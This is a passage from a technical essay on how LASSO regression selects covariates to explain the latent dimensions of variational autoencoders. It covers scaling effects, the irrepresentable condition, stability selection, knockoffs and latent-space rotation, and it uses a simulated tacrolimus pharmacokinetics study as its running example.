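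The prediction matches the more specific of the two accounts in the conference abstract by Perazzolo and colleagues, in which only genotype remains at λ = 0.1. LASSO could not have selected any variable at λ = 1, because a variable that runs from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its covariance with a z of variance one is also at most 0.5.

The exact thresholds depend on what z represents. If a latent dimension followed log clearance alone, without the volume, every threshold would be about 1.6 times as high. Albumin's coefficient would then stay non-zero until λ reached 0.0084, and all four covariates would still have non-zero coefficients at λ = 0.008, one of the tested values.

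The last row of the table covers the two noise variables. They are independent of z, but their covariance with it in a finite sample is not exactly zero. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so with 10,000 patients its chance covariance with z has a standard deviation of 0.29/√10,000, or about 0.003. The probability that a given noise variable gets a non-zero coefficient is about 97% at λ = 0.0001, 49% at 0.002, 8% at 0.005 and under 1% at 0.008. These probabilities are consistent with the report that noise coefficients were "zero or close to zero". A non-zero coefficient at the two lowest values of λ is therefore very weak evidence that a covariate matters.

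### Scaling and coding

Under min–max scaling, albumin's covariance is less than twice the typical chance covariance of a noise variable. If every column were scaled to variance one instead, it would be four times the typical chance covariance. Min–max scaling shrinks a normally distributed covariate much more than a uniform or categorical one, so it favours the noise variables over albumin.

The decoy ethnicity also benefits. It has five equally common categories, and one-hot coding gives each its own column of zeros and ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4. At λ = 0.005, each column has about a 21% chance of a non-zero coefficient, so at least one of the five is more likely than not to be selected. Weight, a single normally distributed column, has almost no chance of being selected at that λ. Under the assumptions above, a λ that selects the four true covariates and nothing else would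 exist in only about 30% of simulated datasets. If every column were scaled to variance one, such a λ would almost always exist.

Min–max scaling also depends on the most extreme patients. With 100 patients, the range of a normally distributed covariate is typically about 5 standard deviations, so its standard deviation after scaling is 0.20. With 10,000 patients, it falls to 0.13. Collecting more data therefore increases the effective penalty on age relative to the penalty on genotype, whose range is fixed.

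The scaling of the covariates can change which LASSO coefficients are zero. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted the LASSO to four datasets after either standardising the columns or dividing each by its largest absolute value, and chose λ by cross-validation each time. In one dataset, the five covariates with the largest coefficients after standardisation all had coefficients of zero under the other scaling.

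Even standardising does not treat all covariates alike. If a proportion q of patients carry a gene variant that raises z by a fixed amount b, and the variant is coded 0 or 1, its covariance with z is b·q(1 − q), or b·√(q(1 − q)) after standardising. So a variant carried by 5% of patients drops out at a λ about 5.3 times lower than one carried by half of them, or 2.3 times lower with standardised columns, although the effect on each carrier is the same. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing the column by its variance, q(1 − q), removes this dependence on q. However, this makes estimates noisier for rare variants, and for very rare ones the noise can overwhelm the penalty. They recommend basing the scaling on knowledge of the data where possible, since any choice implies a judgement about how large a change in age is comparable to having a variant.

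One-hot coding can also produce a coefficient of zero for a category that matters. Perazzolo and colleagues one-hot encoded the categorical covariates but do not make clear whether these included genotype. If they did, genotype would have three columns, one for each variant. With equally common genotypes and an unpenalised intercept, the LASSO always gives the genotype with the middle average a coefficient of zero, because the penalty is smallest when the intercept equals that average and only the other two genotypes need coefficients. At λ = 0.01, in the model above, the coefficients are −0.56, 0 and 0.31. The second genotype still matters, since clearance is 64% higher at G = 2 than at G = 1. If the analyst drops the first column and treats G = 1 as the reference, both remaining coefficients are non-zero, at 0.50 and 0.84. The group LASSO, a variant that keeps or drops all columns of a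 covariate together, avoids this problem.

### When an irrelevant covariate enters first

So far, the irrelevant covariates have been uncorrelated with the relevant ones, so the LASSO can separate them given a large enough sample. If the two groups are correlated, the LASSO can select the wrong set even with unlimited data and no noise.

Suppose z = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each. All three have variance one. x₃ is irrelevant because x₁ and x₂ determine z completely. But x₃ enters the LASSO model first, because its covariance with z is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while x₁ and x₂ each have a covariance of 1 with z.

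| λ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Below λ = 0.7, the coefficient of x₃ is 5λ/7, which is zero only at λ = 0, and no positive λ gives the correct set.

To see why, suppose the LASSO had selected only x₁ and x₂. It would have shrunk both coefficients to 1 − λ, leaving λ(x₁ + x₂) unexplained. The covariance of this remainder with x₃ is 1.2λ, which is greater than λ, so the LASSO must select x₃ too. Lowering λ doesn't prevent this, because the remainder shrinks in proportion.

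Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, turned this into a general rule, the irrepresentable condition. To check it, one regresses each irrelevant covariate on all the relevant ones, reverses the sign of each coefficient whose covariate has a negative effect on z, and adds up the coefficients. The absolute value of the total must be less than 1 for every irrelevant covariate, and in the example it is 1.2. Zhao and Yu proved that, when the number of covariates is fixed, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the LASSO to find the right set as the sample grows, apart from a technicality about totals that approach 1.

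Whether LASSO can exclude x₃ also depends on the signs of the true effects. If z were x₁ − x₂, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and LASSO could exclude x₃. Zhao and Yu simulated two similar cases with 1,000 observations. When the true effects were 2 and 3, LASSO selected the irrelevant covariate first and never dropped it, but when they were −2 and 3, LASSO excluded it at a suitable λ. The same list of covariates can therefore give a correct selection for one latent dimension and a wrong one for another.

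Zhao and Yu also generated random correlation matrices to see how often the condition holds. With 8 covariates, it held in 73% of matrices when 2 were relevant and in 34% when 4 were. With 32 covariates, 8 of them relevant, it held in 22%. The correlations in these matrices were fairly strong, and those between real covariates may be weaker. With four relevant covariates, the condition holds if no two covariates have a correlation above about 1/7 in absolute value. The tacrolimus simulation meets this bound if its covariates are independent, apart from the columns that one-hot coding creates, but data on real patients could easily exceed it.

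An analyst can't check the condition directly, because it depends on which covariates are relevant, but can check it for a proposed set. If the LASSO selects {x₁, x₂} and a rejected covariate has a total above 1, the LASSO would have had trouble selecting that set if x₁ and x₂ were the relevant covariates.

### The best λ for prediction selects too much

The λ that cross-validation picks is usually too low for selecting covariates, even when they are all uncorrelated.

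An example has one relevant covariate with a large effect and ten irrelevant ones, all with variance one. The chance covariances have standard deviation τ, which is proportional to 1/√n. Raising λ reduces the error from the irrelevant covariates' coefficients, but it also shrinks the relevant coefficient by λ, which adds λ² to the expected squared prediction error. The total error is smallest at λ ≈ 1.18τ. At that penalty, each irrelevant covariate has a 24% chance of being selected, and at least one is selected about 93% of the time. With a hundred times as many patients, τ and the best λ are both a tenth as large, and the percentages are the same. At λ = 3τ, the chance of any false selection would be only about 3%, but the prediction error from shrinkage would be several times higher.

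Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved that with one relevant covariate and a growing number of irrelevant, uncorrelated ones, the probability that the best λ for prediction selects the wrong set tends to 1. With a fixed number of covariates, the chance that this λ selects irrelevant ones does not tend to 0. A larger λ can select the right set, but only under further conditions, including a minimum strength for the relevant relationships. Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, also found that tuning for prediction accuracy generally gives inconsistent selection.

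The one-standard-error rule increases λ, which helps exclude false selections, but the size of the increase depends on how noisy the cross-validation errors are, not on an estimate of how many selections are false. So if an attribution study reports only that it chose λ by cross-validation, some of the small non-zero coefficients are probably noise.

### False selections early on the path

Raising λ to keep only the strongest covariates can still leave irrelevant ones in the model when many covariates are relevant, as Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*. They simulated 1,010 cases and 1,000 independent covariates, of which 200 had equally strong effects, far above the noise. Ordinary least squares ranked all 200 above the other 800. As λ fell, LASSO selected an average of only 32 relevant covariates before the first irrelevant one. By the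 time it had selected all 200, an average of 15% of the selected covariates were irrelevant.

They proved that the problem persists even with no noise, in the limit where the numbers of cases, covariates and relevant covariates grow in proportion. The cause is what they call shrinkage noise. The LASSO shrinks every coefficient, so part of each selected covariate's effect stays unexplained. When many covariates are selected, the sum of these unexplained parts correlates by chance with irrelevant covariates.

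Their argument allows a rough estimate of how many irrelevant covariates the LASSO selects. After it has selected k independent relevant covariates, the chance covariance between the residual and an irrelevant covariate has a standard deviation of about λ√(k/(n − k)). The irrelevant covariate enters if the magnitude of this covariance exceeds λ. With k = 200 and n = 1,010, the standard deviation is 0.50λ, so about 4.4% of the 800 irrelevant covariates should enter. That gives 35 false selections alongside 200 true ones, so 15% of the selected covariates are irrelevant, the same share as in the simulations.

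Su and colleagues also tried a much sparser case, with 18 relevant covariates out of 1,000 and 250 cases. Without noise, the formula predicts 0.3 false selections, which is just under 2% of the selected set. They found 1.7%. Adding noise raised the observed share to 13.4%.

The tacrolimus study has four relevant covariates and 10,000 patients, so the standard deviation is 0.02λ. Shrinkage noise is negligible at that size, and the study's false selections come from ordinary chance covariances. Shrinkage noise matters more when a latent dimension depends on hundreds of genes but there are only a few hundred samples. Consecutive snapshots of a molecular simulation are similar, so the effective n can be much smaller than the number of snapshots.

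### Correcting the shrinkage

Shrinkage can also severely distort the relative sizes of the coefficients. In the tacrolimus calculation at λ = 0.005, the coefficient for genotype is 97% of its unpenalised value, while the coefficient for albumin is about 5% of its unpenalised value.

The simplest remedy is to use the LASSO only to choose the covariates, then refit them with little or no penalty. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, do this to predict the activity of individual neurons in macaque visual cortex, using the units of a neural network as covariates. For each neuron, the LASSO selects roughly k units, with k between 5 and 1,000, and ridge regression then re-estimates their coefficients. This is a variant of the relaxed LASSO.

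Refitting by least squares removes the shrinkage from the coefficients but doesn't change which covariates are selected. In the three-covariate example, the LASSO selects all three at λ = 0.1, and refitting gives the correct coefficients of 1, 1 and 0. At λ = 0.9, it selects only x₃, and refitting raises its coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2, further from the correct value of 0.

The adaptive LASSO, which Zou (2006) proposed in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, changes the selection step. It first fits ordinary least squares, then divides each covariate's penalty by the absolute value of its least-squares coefficient, so covariates with larger coefficients get smaller penalties. In the three-covariate example, x₃ has a least-squares coefficient of zero, so its penalty is infinite and the adaptive LASSO excludes it at every λ.

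For uncorrelated covariates with variance one, the adaptive LASSO drops a covariate when λ reaches the square of its covariance with z. Squaring widens the gaps between covariates. In the tacrolimus calculation, albumin's covariance is about four times the typical chance value, and its square is about 17 times the square of that value. Larsson and Wallin point out that the adaptive LASSO is a form of scaling, with factors that come from the outcome as well as the covariates. The method needs a reasonably accurate first fit, which is hard to get when covariates outnumber cases or are nearly collinear.

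A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients, instead of their sizes, avoids shrinkage. Su and colleagues prove that it can separate relevant from irrelevant covariates perfectly in a setting where the LASSO cannot, provided the effects are strong enough. The tacrolimus study didn't need the LASSO for computational reasons, because its nine covariates have only 512 subsets, and a computer can fit all of them in seconds. The usual objection to penalizing the number of coefficients, that it requires comparing every subset, applies to longer lists of covariates, where the comparison becomes impossible.

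### The case for screening

Some statisticians defend the LASSO as a screening method, meant to shorten a long list of candidate covariates without losing the relevant ones. A later step can remove false selections but can't recover covariates the LASSO missed, so they treat missed covariates as the more serious error. Zhao and Yu mention a two-stage procedure in which a best-subset search follows the LASSO. It selected the right model in their simulations, even though the LASSO alone can fail to do so.

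The defence works if λ is low, the relevant effects are large enough to exceed it, and a second stage follows. The tacrolimus data could meet all three conditions. At λ = 0.002, LASSO should keep all four true covariates and several decoys. An ordinary regression on the variables it keeps would then give albumin a t-statistic of about 4.4, while a noise variable would typically have one of about 1 in absolute value.

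The second stage should use different patients, because a covariate that LASSO selected by chance will tend to look significant in the same data. Among ten irrelevant covariates, the one with the strongest association passes a 5% significance test about 40% of the time. If the 10,000 patients were split in half, albumin would still have a t-statistic of about 3.1.

Perazzolo and colleagues describe no second stage and interpret the selected covariates directly. Screening also gives only limited support for interpreting the zeros, because the size of the correlation that a zero rules out depends on λ and on the scaling. Suppose weight has a standard deviation of 0.13 after min–max scaling, is uncorrelated with the other covariates, and has a coefficient of zero. At λ = 0.002, its sample correlation with z can be at most 0.002/0.13, or about 0.015. At λ = 0.1, it could be as high as 0.77.

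## Whether the same covariates would be selected again

A set of covariates that is right for one sample may not be selected in another. In the tacrolimus calculation, albumin's covariance with z is about 0.0053, and its sampling error with 10,000 patients is about 0.0013. At λ = 0.005, the LASSO would therefore select albumin in a little under 60% of new samples of that size. An analyst with only one sample would see whether albumin was selected, but not that the result was close to a coin toss.

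### Measuring stability

Stability is how much the selected set stays the same when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as the sample of cases, the penalty strength or the training run. A set can be stable under one of these changes and not another, so a stability figure means little unless the analyst says what varied. Analysts usually draw M bootstrap samples (random samples of the cases, with replacement), fit the LASSO to each, and compare the M selected sets.

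The simplest comparison is the Jaccard overlap of two sets, which is the number of covariates in both divided by the number in at least one. Averaged over all pairs of runs, it is 1 if every run gives the same set. Its weakness is that long selected sets overlap by chance. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 published measures, found that each lacked at least one of five properties they wanted, and proposed a new one. Let fⱼ be the share of the M runs that select covariate j, k̄ the average number of covariates selected, and p the number available. Their index is

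Φ = 1 − [(1/p) Σⱼ sⱼ²] / [(k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p)], with sⱼ² = M/(M − 1) · fⱼ(1 − fⱼ).

The numerator is the average variance of the select-or-drop decision, which is zero if every run agrees. The denominator is the value expected if each run picked its covariates at random. So Φ is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for random ones. Φ equals Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from research on rater agreement, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

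Suppose four runs choose from four covariates. All four select genotype, two also select age, the other two also select weight, and none selects albumin. The average Jaccard overlap is 0.56, compared with an expected 0.39 if each run picked two covariates at random. Φ, which corrects for this chance overlap, is 0.33. Because of the correction, Φ would rise to 0.65 if the list also contained 36 covariates that no run selected, even though the disagreement between age and weight would be unchanged. Φ is therefore hard to compare between studies with lists of very different lengths.

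Φ can be low even when the covariates are uncorrelated. The previous section's example has one relevant covariate and ten irrelevant ones, all uncorrelated. Over many samples, Φ would be about 0.23 at the best λ for prediction and 0.97 at the higher penalty of 3τ.

A selection can be stable and still be wrong. In the tacrolimus calculation at λ = 0.1, the LASSO selects only genotype in practically every sample, so Φ is 1 even though three true covariates are missing. When the irrepresentable condition fails, the LASSO can also select the same wrong covariate every time.

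### Why near-identical covariates swap places

If two covariates are exact copies, the coefficient pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same sum of absolute values, so the LASSO objective is equal for all three. The solution returned then depends on the software's internal order of operations. If the covariates differ slightly, there is usually a unique solution, but it depends on small chance variations in the sample.

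Take two standardised covariates with a correlation ρ between them and sample covariances c₁ and c₂ with z, where c₁ is the larger. With only the first in the model, its coefficient is c₁ − λ, and the second has a remaining covariance of c₂ − ρ(c₁ − λ). The second stays out if this is no more than λ, which rearranges to

c₁ − c₂ ≥ (1 − ρ)(c₁ − λ).

Suppose ρ is 0.99, both true covariances are 0.5, and λ is 0.1. The LASSO then excludes one covariate if the sample covariances differ by as little as 0.004. The sampling error of that difference is √(2(1 − ρ)) · σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the part of z that neither covariate explains, here about 0.87. With 100 cases the error is 0.012, three times the difference needed to exclude a covariate. The table gives the resulting chance that the LASSO keeps both.

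| Cases | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 20% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 59% |

Otherwise the LASSO nearly always keeps just one of the covariates, and each is equally likely to be kept. A stronger penalty makes this worse because it narrows the margin. More cases help, but if the covariates were ten times closer to identical (ρ = 0.999), the same percentages would require ten times as many cases.

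The predictions hardly change if the coefficient of 0.4 is on the second covariate instead of the first; the two sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.99. The predictions can therefore be stable when the selected set is not, and cross-validation error measures only the stability of the predictions.

The sampling error is also proportional to σ. If the covariates determine z exactly and linearly, σ is zero and the LASSO selects the same covariates in every sample. This is an advantage of encoder-input covariates when the encoder is close to linear. External covariates usually leave much of z unexplained, so they are more likely to be swapped.

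As the table shows, LASSO can keep more than one of several correlated descriptors when there is enough data and the penalty is weak, so the warning from Trizio and colleagues that it will keep only one is too strong as a general rule. The warning is reasonable for molecular simulation, though, because distances between neighbouring atoms can easily have correlations above 0.99 and the effective number of independent snapshots is often small. They suggest filtering the descriptors before the fit.

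### Ten samples of houses

The best-known demonstration is in *Machine Learning* (Mullainathan and Spiess, 2017), which used the 2011 American Housing Survey to predict the logarithm of a home's value. The data covered 51,808 homes and 150 variables, plus 12 indicators of missing data. Mullainathan and Spiess first tuned λ on a random tenth of the homes. They then divided all the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000, fitted the LASSO to each part at that λ, and plotted which coefficients were non-zero.

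The LASSO left more than half the variables unused in each of the ten parts, but few variables were consistently selected or consistently left out. The share of variance explained stayed roughly constant. Mullainathan and Spiess attribute the changes in selection to correlated variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, that can substitute for each other in the prediction. An analyst using ordinary regression would see a sign of this in the large standard errors on both variables, but a standard LASSO fit does not provide standard errors.

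They kept λ fixed to separate this problem from unstable tuning, and report that tuning λ again in each part gives similar results. The evidence is a plot rather than a stability index, so it doesn't measure how unstable the selection is. They chose λ for prediction, so some of the instability probably comes from irrelevant variables that pass the threshold by chance. Still, 5,000 cases is more than many attribution studies have, and a researcher with any one of the ten parts would have had no reason to doubt the resulting list.

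### The conflict between sparsity and stability

A theorem seems to imply that unstable selection is unavoidable. In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove that no learning algorithm can be both sparse and uniformly stable. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one case from any possible training set changes the loss on any possible new case by no more than a bound that shrinks as the number of training cases, n, grows. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for ridge regression but doesn't shrink for the LASSO.

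*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) uses duplicate covariates in its proof for the LASSO. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal for every patient except the last, who has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and z = 0. With the last patient in the data, the LASSO can put its whole coefficient on x₁, which fits that patient perfectly. Without the last patient, putting the same coefficient on x₂ is equally good, and a solver may return that solution. Its prediction for the last patient is wrong by the size of the coefficient. Without the last patient, the two solutions remain equally good however many patients with x₁ = x₂ are added.

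This result concerns predictions in the worst case, so it doesn't show that the selected set will vary much in a typical dataset. The housing example is nearly the reverse, since its predictions are steady even though the selected sets vary. The selected set can also be stable when some coefficients are zero. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) shows that, for a method that directly limits the number of non-zero coefficients, the selected set is stable with high probability if the effects are strong enough.

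The theorem is relevant to attribution in one way. The damaging case in its proof is a patient for whom two covariates that normally agree do not. If an analyst uses the sparse model to explain that patient's latent value, the explanation depends on which of the two covariates the LASSO happened to select.

### Keeping duplicates together with the elastic net

The elastic net's squared penalty, (λ₂/2) Σⱼ βⱼ², breaks the tie between exact copies. The squares sum to 1 for the pair (1, 0) and to 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so the even split wins. For near-copies with positive coefficients, subtracting one covariate's optimality condition from the other's gives

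β₁ − β₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − ρ + λ₂).

With ρ = 0.99 and no squared penalty, the denominator is 0.01, so the LASSO magnifies any accidental difference in covariance a hundredfold. A squared penalty of λ₂ = 0.1 reduces the factor to about nine. It also raises the difference needed to exclude one of the covariates from 0.004 to 0.04. In the example with 100 cases and λ = 0.1, the chance of keeping both rises from 26% to over 99%.

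Nogueira and colleagues tested LASSO and the elastic net on simulated data with 2,000 cases, two classes and 100 covariates, of which 50 were relevant. In the hardest version, the relevant covariates had correlations of 0.8 with each other. At the λ with the best likelihood, LASSO selected 12 of the 50 relevant covariates and 12 irrelevant ones. Taking stability into account led to a larger λ, at which LASSO selected 11 relevant covariates and no irrelevant ones. The elastic net did much better. Its stability index rose from 0.34 at the λ with the best likelihood to 0.98 at a larger λ, while its classification error stayed at 14%. At the larger λ, the elastic net selected all 50 relevant covariates in every one of 100 bootstrap samples and rarely selected irrelevant ones.

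So it can be worth choosing λ for stability as well as accuracy, since here the extra stability barely reduced accuracy. However, the simulation favors the elastic net because all the correlated covariates are relevant. The elastic net will also keep an irrelevant covariate that closely resembles a relevant one. The grouping effect follows from the algebra, so it holds wherever z comes from, including an encoder trained on the same cases, but it does not bound the number of false selections.

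### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed stability selection in 2010 to turn repeated fits into a selection rule with such a bound. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsamples, each with half the cases.
2. Fit the LASSO to each subsample over a chosen range of λ.
3. For each covariate and each λ, compute the share of subsamples in which the coefficient is non-zero.
4. Select the covariates whose share reaches a threshold π, typically between 0.6 and 0.9, for at least one λ in the range.

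Let q be the average number of covariates that the LASSO selects in a subsample anywhere in the range of λ. Then the expected number of irrelevant covariates in the final set is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 900 candidate genes, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8 × 900), or about 0.56 false selections. The analyst controls q by restricting the range of λ. A common recommendation is to set q near √(0.8p), which makes the bound about 1 when π = 0.9.

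The bound is much less useful for short lists of covariates. With the nine tacrolimus covariates, letting the LASSO select four per subsample would give a bound of 2.2 false selections. Lowering the bound to 1 would require a q of at most 2.7, which is too few to expect all four true covariates to pass.

The bound also assumes that the LASSO does at least as well as random guessing and is equally likely to select any of the irrelevant covariates. A near-copy of a relevant covariate breaks the second assumption. Near-copies can also make stability selection miss a real relationship, a problem that Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) call "vote splitting" in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*. Suppose the earlier example with ρ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1 has 200 cases, with 100 in each subsample. Each of the two covariates appears in about 63% of subsamples on average,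 and in roughly six datasets out of ten neither reaches a threshold of 0.9. Stability selection then drops both, although together they are clearly related to z.

In tests on four real datasets, Nogueira and colleagues found that stability selection had a higher average stability index than the LASSO at every setting they tried. On two of the datasets the difference was not statistically significant at some settings.

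One way to fix vote splitting is to group correlated covariates in advance and count a vote for any member as a vote for the group, which works if the covariates fall into clear groups. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need such groups. They compare selected sets by the subspace of predictions each set can produce, instead of by which covariates they contain. Selecting x₂ when only its near-copy x₁ is relevant normally counts as one false selection and one omission. By their measure, each error counts as only 1 − ρ², or about 0.02 at a correlation of ρ = 0.99. A covariate is stable if, in most subsamples, the LASSO selects either it or other covariates that can closely reproduce it.

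The procedure returns several alternative models and a list of covariates that can replace each other. If x₁ and x₂ are near-copies of each other, and so are x₃ and x₄, the output could be the four models that contain one covariate from each pair. In simulations, the procedure had the lowest prediction error and false-positive error of the stability selection variants compared, though the paper's own false-positive measure does not penalize substitutions. On gene expression data, its predictions were similar to or better than those of the other variants, and it selected more covariates.

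### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant covariates among those selected. The analyst creates a synthetic variable, called a knockoff, for each covariate without using z. The knockoffs must correlate with each other as the originals do, and each knockoff must correlate with every other covariate as its original does. In the more general version, swapping a covariate with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all covariates and knockoffs unchanged.

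The analyst then fits the LASSO to the originals and knockoffs together and computes Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, the original's absolute coefficient minus its knockoff's. For an irrelevant covariate, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of values at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant covariates have values at or above t. The method selects every covariate with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

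(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t)

is no more than the target rate.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% requires at least ten selections, so with nine covariates the method would always return an empty set. At a target of 20%, the smallest nonempty selection is five covariates, but the tacrolimus study has only four true ones. Knockoffs therefore suit long lists of covariates, such as genes or atomic contacts.

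Knockoffs don't solve the problem of near-copies either. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, the knockoff of x₁ must also have a correlation of 0.99 with x₂, so its correlation with x₁ itself is at least 0.96. The original and the knockoff are then almost interchangeable in the LASSO, so W₁ is usually small and the method tends to select neither covariate. Knockoffs are also random, so a second draw can give a different selected set from the same data. The guarantee limits false selections on average but doesn't ensure that the same covariates would be selected again.

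### Inference after selection

The usual confidence intervals for the selected coefficients, like the significance tests in the previous section, are not valid when computed on the data used to select the covariates. Selecting covariates with one group of patients and computing the intervals with another solves this, but leaves fewer patients for each stage.

Data fission divides the information in each outcome instead. Lei, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models*, apply it to studies that measure people repeatedly and ask which baseline characteristics predict their starting level and rate of change. If the outcomes Y are normally distributed with a known covariance matrix Σ, the analyst draws random noise W with the same covariance and forms

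Y + τW for selection and Y − W/τ for inference.

The covariance between the two versions is Σ − Σ = 0, so they are independent if the data are normal, and the analyst can use any selection method on the first. With τ = 1, each version has twice the original noise variance. Every participant contributes to both stages, and in simulations by Lei and colleagues this was more efficient than splitting the participants. If the analyst has to estimate Σ, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples.

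The intervals describe the best linear approximation that uses the selected covariates, which need not be the true model. If the LASSO kept x₂ and dropped its near-copy x₁, a valid interval for x₂ can be narrow and far from zero even though another sample would have produced an equally convincing interval for x₁.

### When the encoder was trained on the same cases

These guarantees assume a response measured separately for each case. The values of a latent variable z instead come from an encoder whose weights depend on all the training cases.

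Fresh cases remove most of the difficulty. For a patient who was not in the training data, the frozen encoder is a fixed function, and z depends only on that patient's data. If the method's other assumptions hold, the bound for stability selection and the false discovery rate for knockoffs then apply to this encoder. Data fission would still need z to be roughly normal around its mean, which an encoder does not guarantee. In the tacrolimus study, the new curves used to test the VAE's reconstructions could also have served as fresh cases for the LASSO.

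Reusing the training cases does less harm for some covariates than for others. The knockoff guarantee still holds for external covariates that have no relation to the encoder's inputs once the other covariates are known, such as the noise variables in the tacrolimus study. Training used only the inputs, so it can't have created a link to these covariates. Encoder-input covariates don't have this protection. An overfitted encoder may respond to peculiarities of its training cases, and the LASSO may then pick up relationships that disappear on new cases.

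Resampling with a frozen encoder also doesn't show how much the selection depends on the training run. That is acceptable if the claim is about one specific network. A claim about what networks of this kind learn from such data requires retraining, preferably on a new sample and from a new random start, and then a new LASSO fit. Latent dimensions can change order or mix between runs, so the analyst can't simply compare the covariates selected for z₁ in each run. Novelli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing descriptors for matching states when they repeated their chignolin analysis with a new network. The close agreement they found is encouraging, but it is a single repetition on a very small protein.

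### Whether a swap matters

If two covariates are interchangeable, it matters little for a summary or a prediction which one the LASSO selects. A pharmacologist who wants to predict drug concentrations can use body weight or lean body mass, provided the two remain closely correlated in future patients. The steady accuracy in the housing data supports this.

The choice of covariate changes what the explanation implies. If a latent dimension follows body weight rather than lean mass, two patients with the same lean mass and different amounts of fat should tend to have different latent values. When the two covariates have a correlation of 0.99, the data contain very little evidence about which one the dimension follows, but the LASSO will often select only one. The angle that changed in the chignolin repetition is a similar case. The side chains of residues 6 and 8 both separate the two folded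 substates, but they are different parts of the molecule, and a chemist who read only one of the two results would examine only one of the side chains.

It is more accurate to report the group, as in "weight or lean mass", and the lists of substitutes from Zhang and colleagues make this possible. Filtering the covariates beforehand, as Trizio and colleagues suggest, also gives a list that is easier to read and more likely to recur. But part of that stability comes from the analyst, who has already chosen between near-copies, a choice the LASSO would have made by chance.

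## Whether single latent dimensions are the right thing to explain

An attribution for z₁ is only as meaningful as z₁. Even if the LASSO had unlimited data and set exactly the right coefficients to zero, the covariates it selected for z₁ would still depend on how the network happens to divide its information between the latent dimensions.

### Rotating the latent space

Suppose an encoder outputs z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, where the covariates x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. A second encoder outputs the same pair after a 45-degree rotation:

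z₁′ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

The second decoder rotates the pair back and then applies the first decoder, so every reconstruction is identical. The new latents also fit the prior equally well. They are uncorrelated with variance one, and an isotropic Gaussian (one with the same variance in every direction) doesn't change when rotated.

The attributions differ between the two encoders. At λ = 0.1, the LASSO gives the first encoder's z₁ a coefficient of 0.9 for x₁ and zero for x₂, and the reverse for z₂. For the second encoder, every covariance is 0.71 in absolute value, so all four coefficients are ±0.61 and each dimension is attributed to both covariates. Pooling the covariates selected for the two dimensions doesn't always remove the difference. At λ = 0.8, the LASSO selects both covariates for the first encoder and none for the second.

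*DSReg* (2026) points out that no criterion that depends only on the distribution of Gaussian latents can detect such a rotation. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in classical factor analysis, where researchers often pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result. For any latent distribution with independent dimensions, Gaussian or not, infinitely many one-to-one mappings leave the distribution unchanged but make every new dimension depend on every old one. With a matching decoder, the distribution of the data is also unchanged, so a method that uses only the data cannot identify the original dimensions. The theorem covers arbitrary models and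 data, and it does not settle whether a particular method will find meaningful axes in data with a suitable structure.

### The axes that a VAE favours

The usual VAE favours some axes over others. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the noise that the encoder adds. The encoder returns a separate σ for each latent dimension, so the noise is independent across dimensions (a diagonal posterior). Rotating the latents would generally make the noise correlated, and this kind of encoder can't represent correlated noise, so the rotated network is not equivalent to the original.

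Their example is a decoder that maps (z₁, z₂) to (4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂, 5z₁ − z₂). Noise in the latents adds

50σ₁² + 3σ₂²

to the expected squared error, since 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. When both σ values are small, the KL term depends on them almost entirely through −ln σ₁² − ln σ₂², and so only through their product. If the product is 1, the smallest possible error from the noise is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, the added error is 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂², and its minimum is 52.4. The original axes are better because the decoder is much less sensitive to z₂ than to z₁, so the encoder can put most of the noise in z₂.

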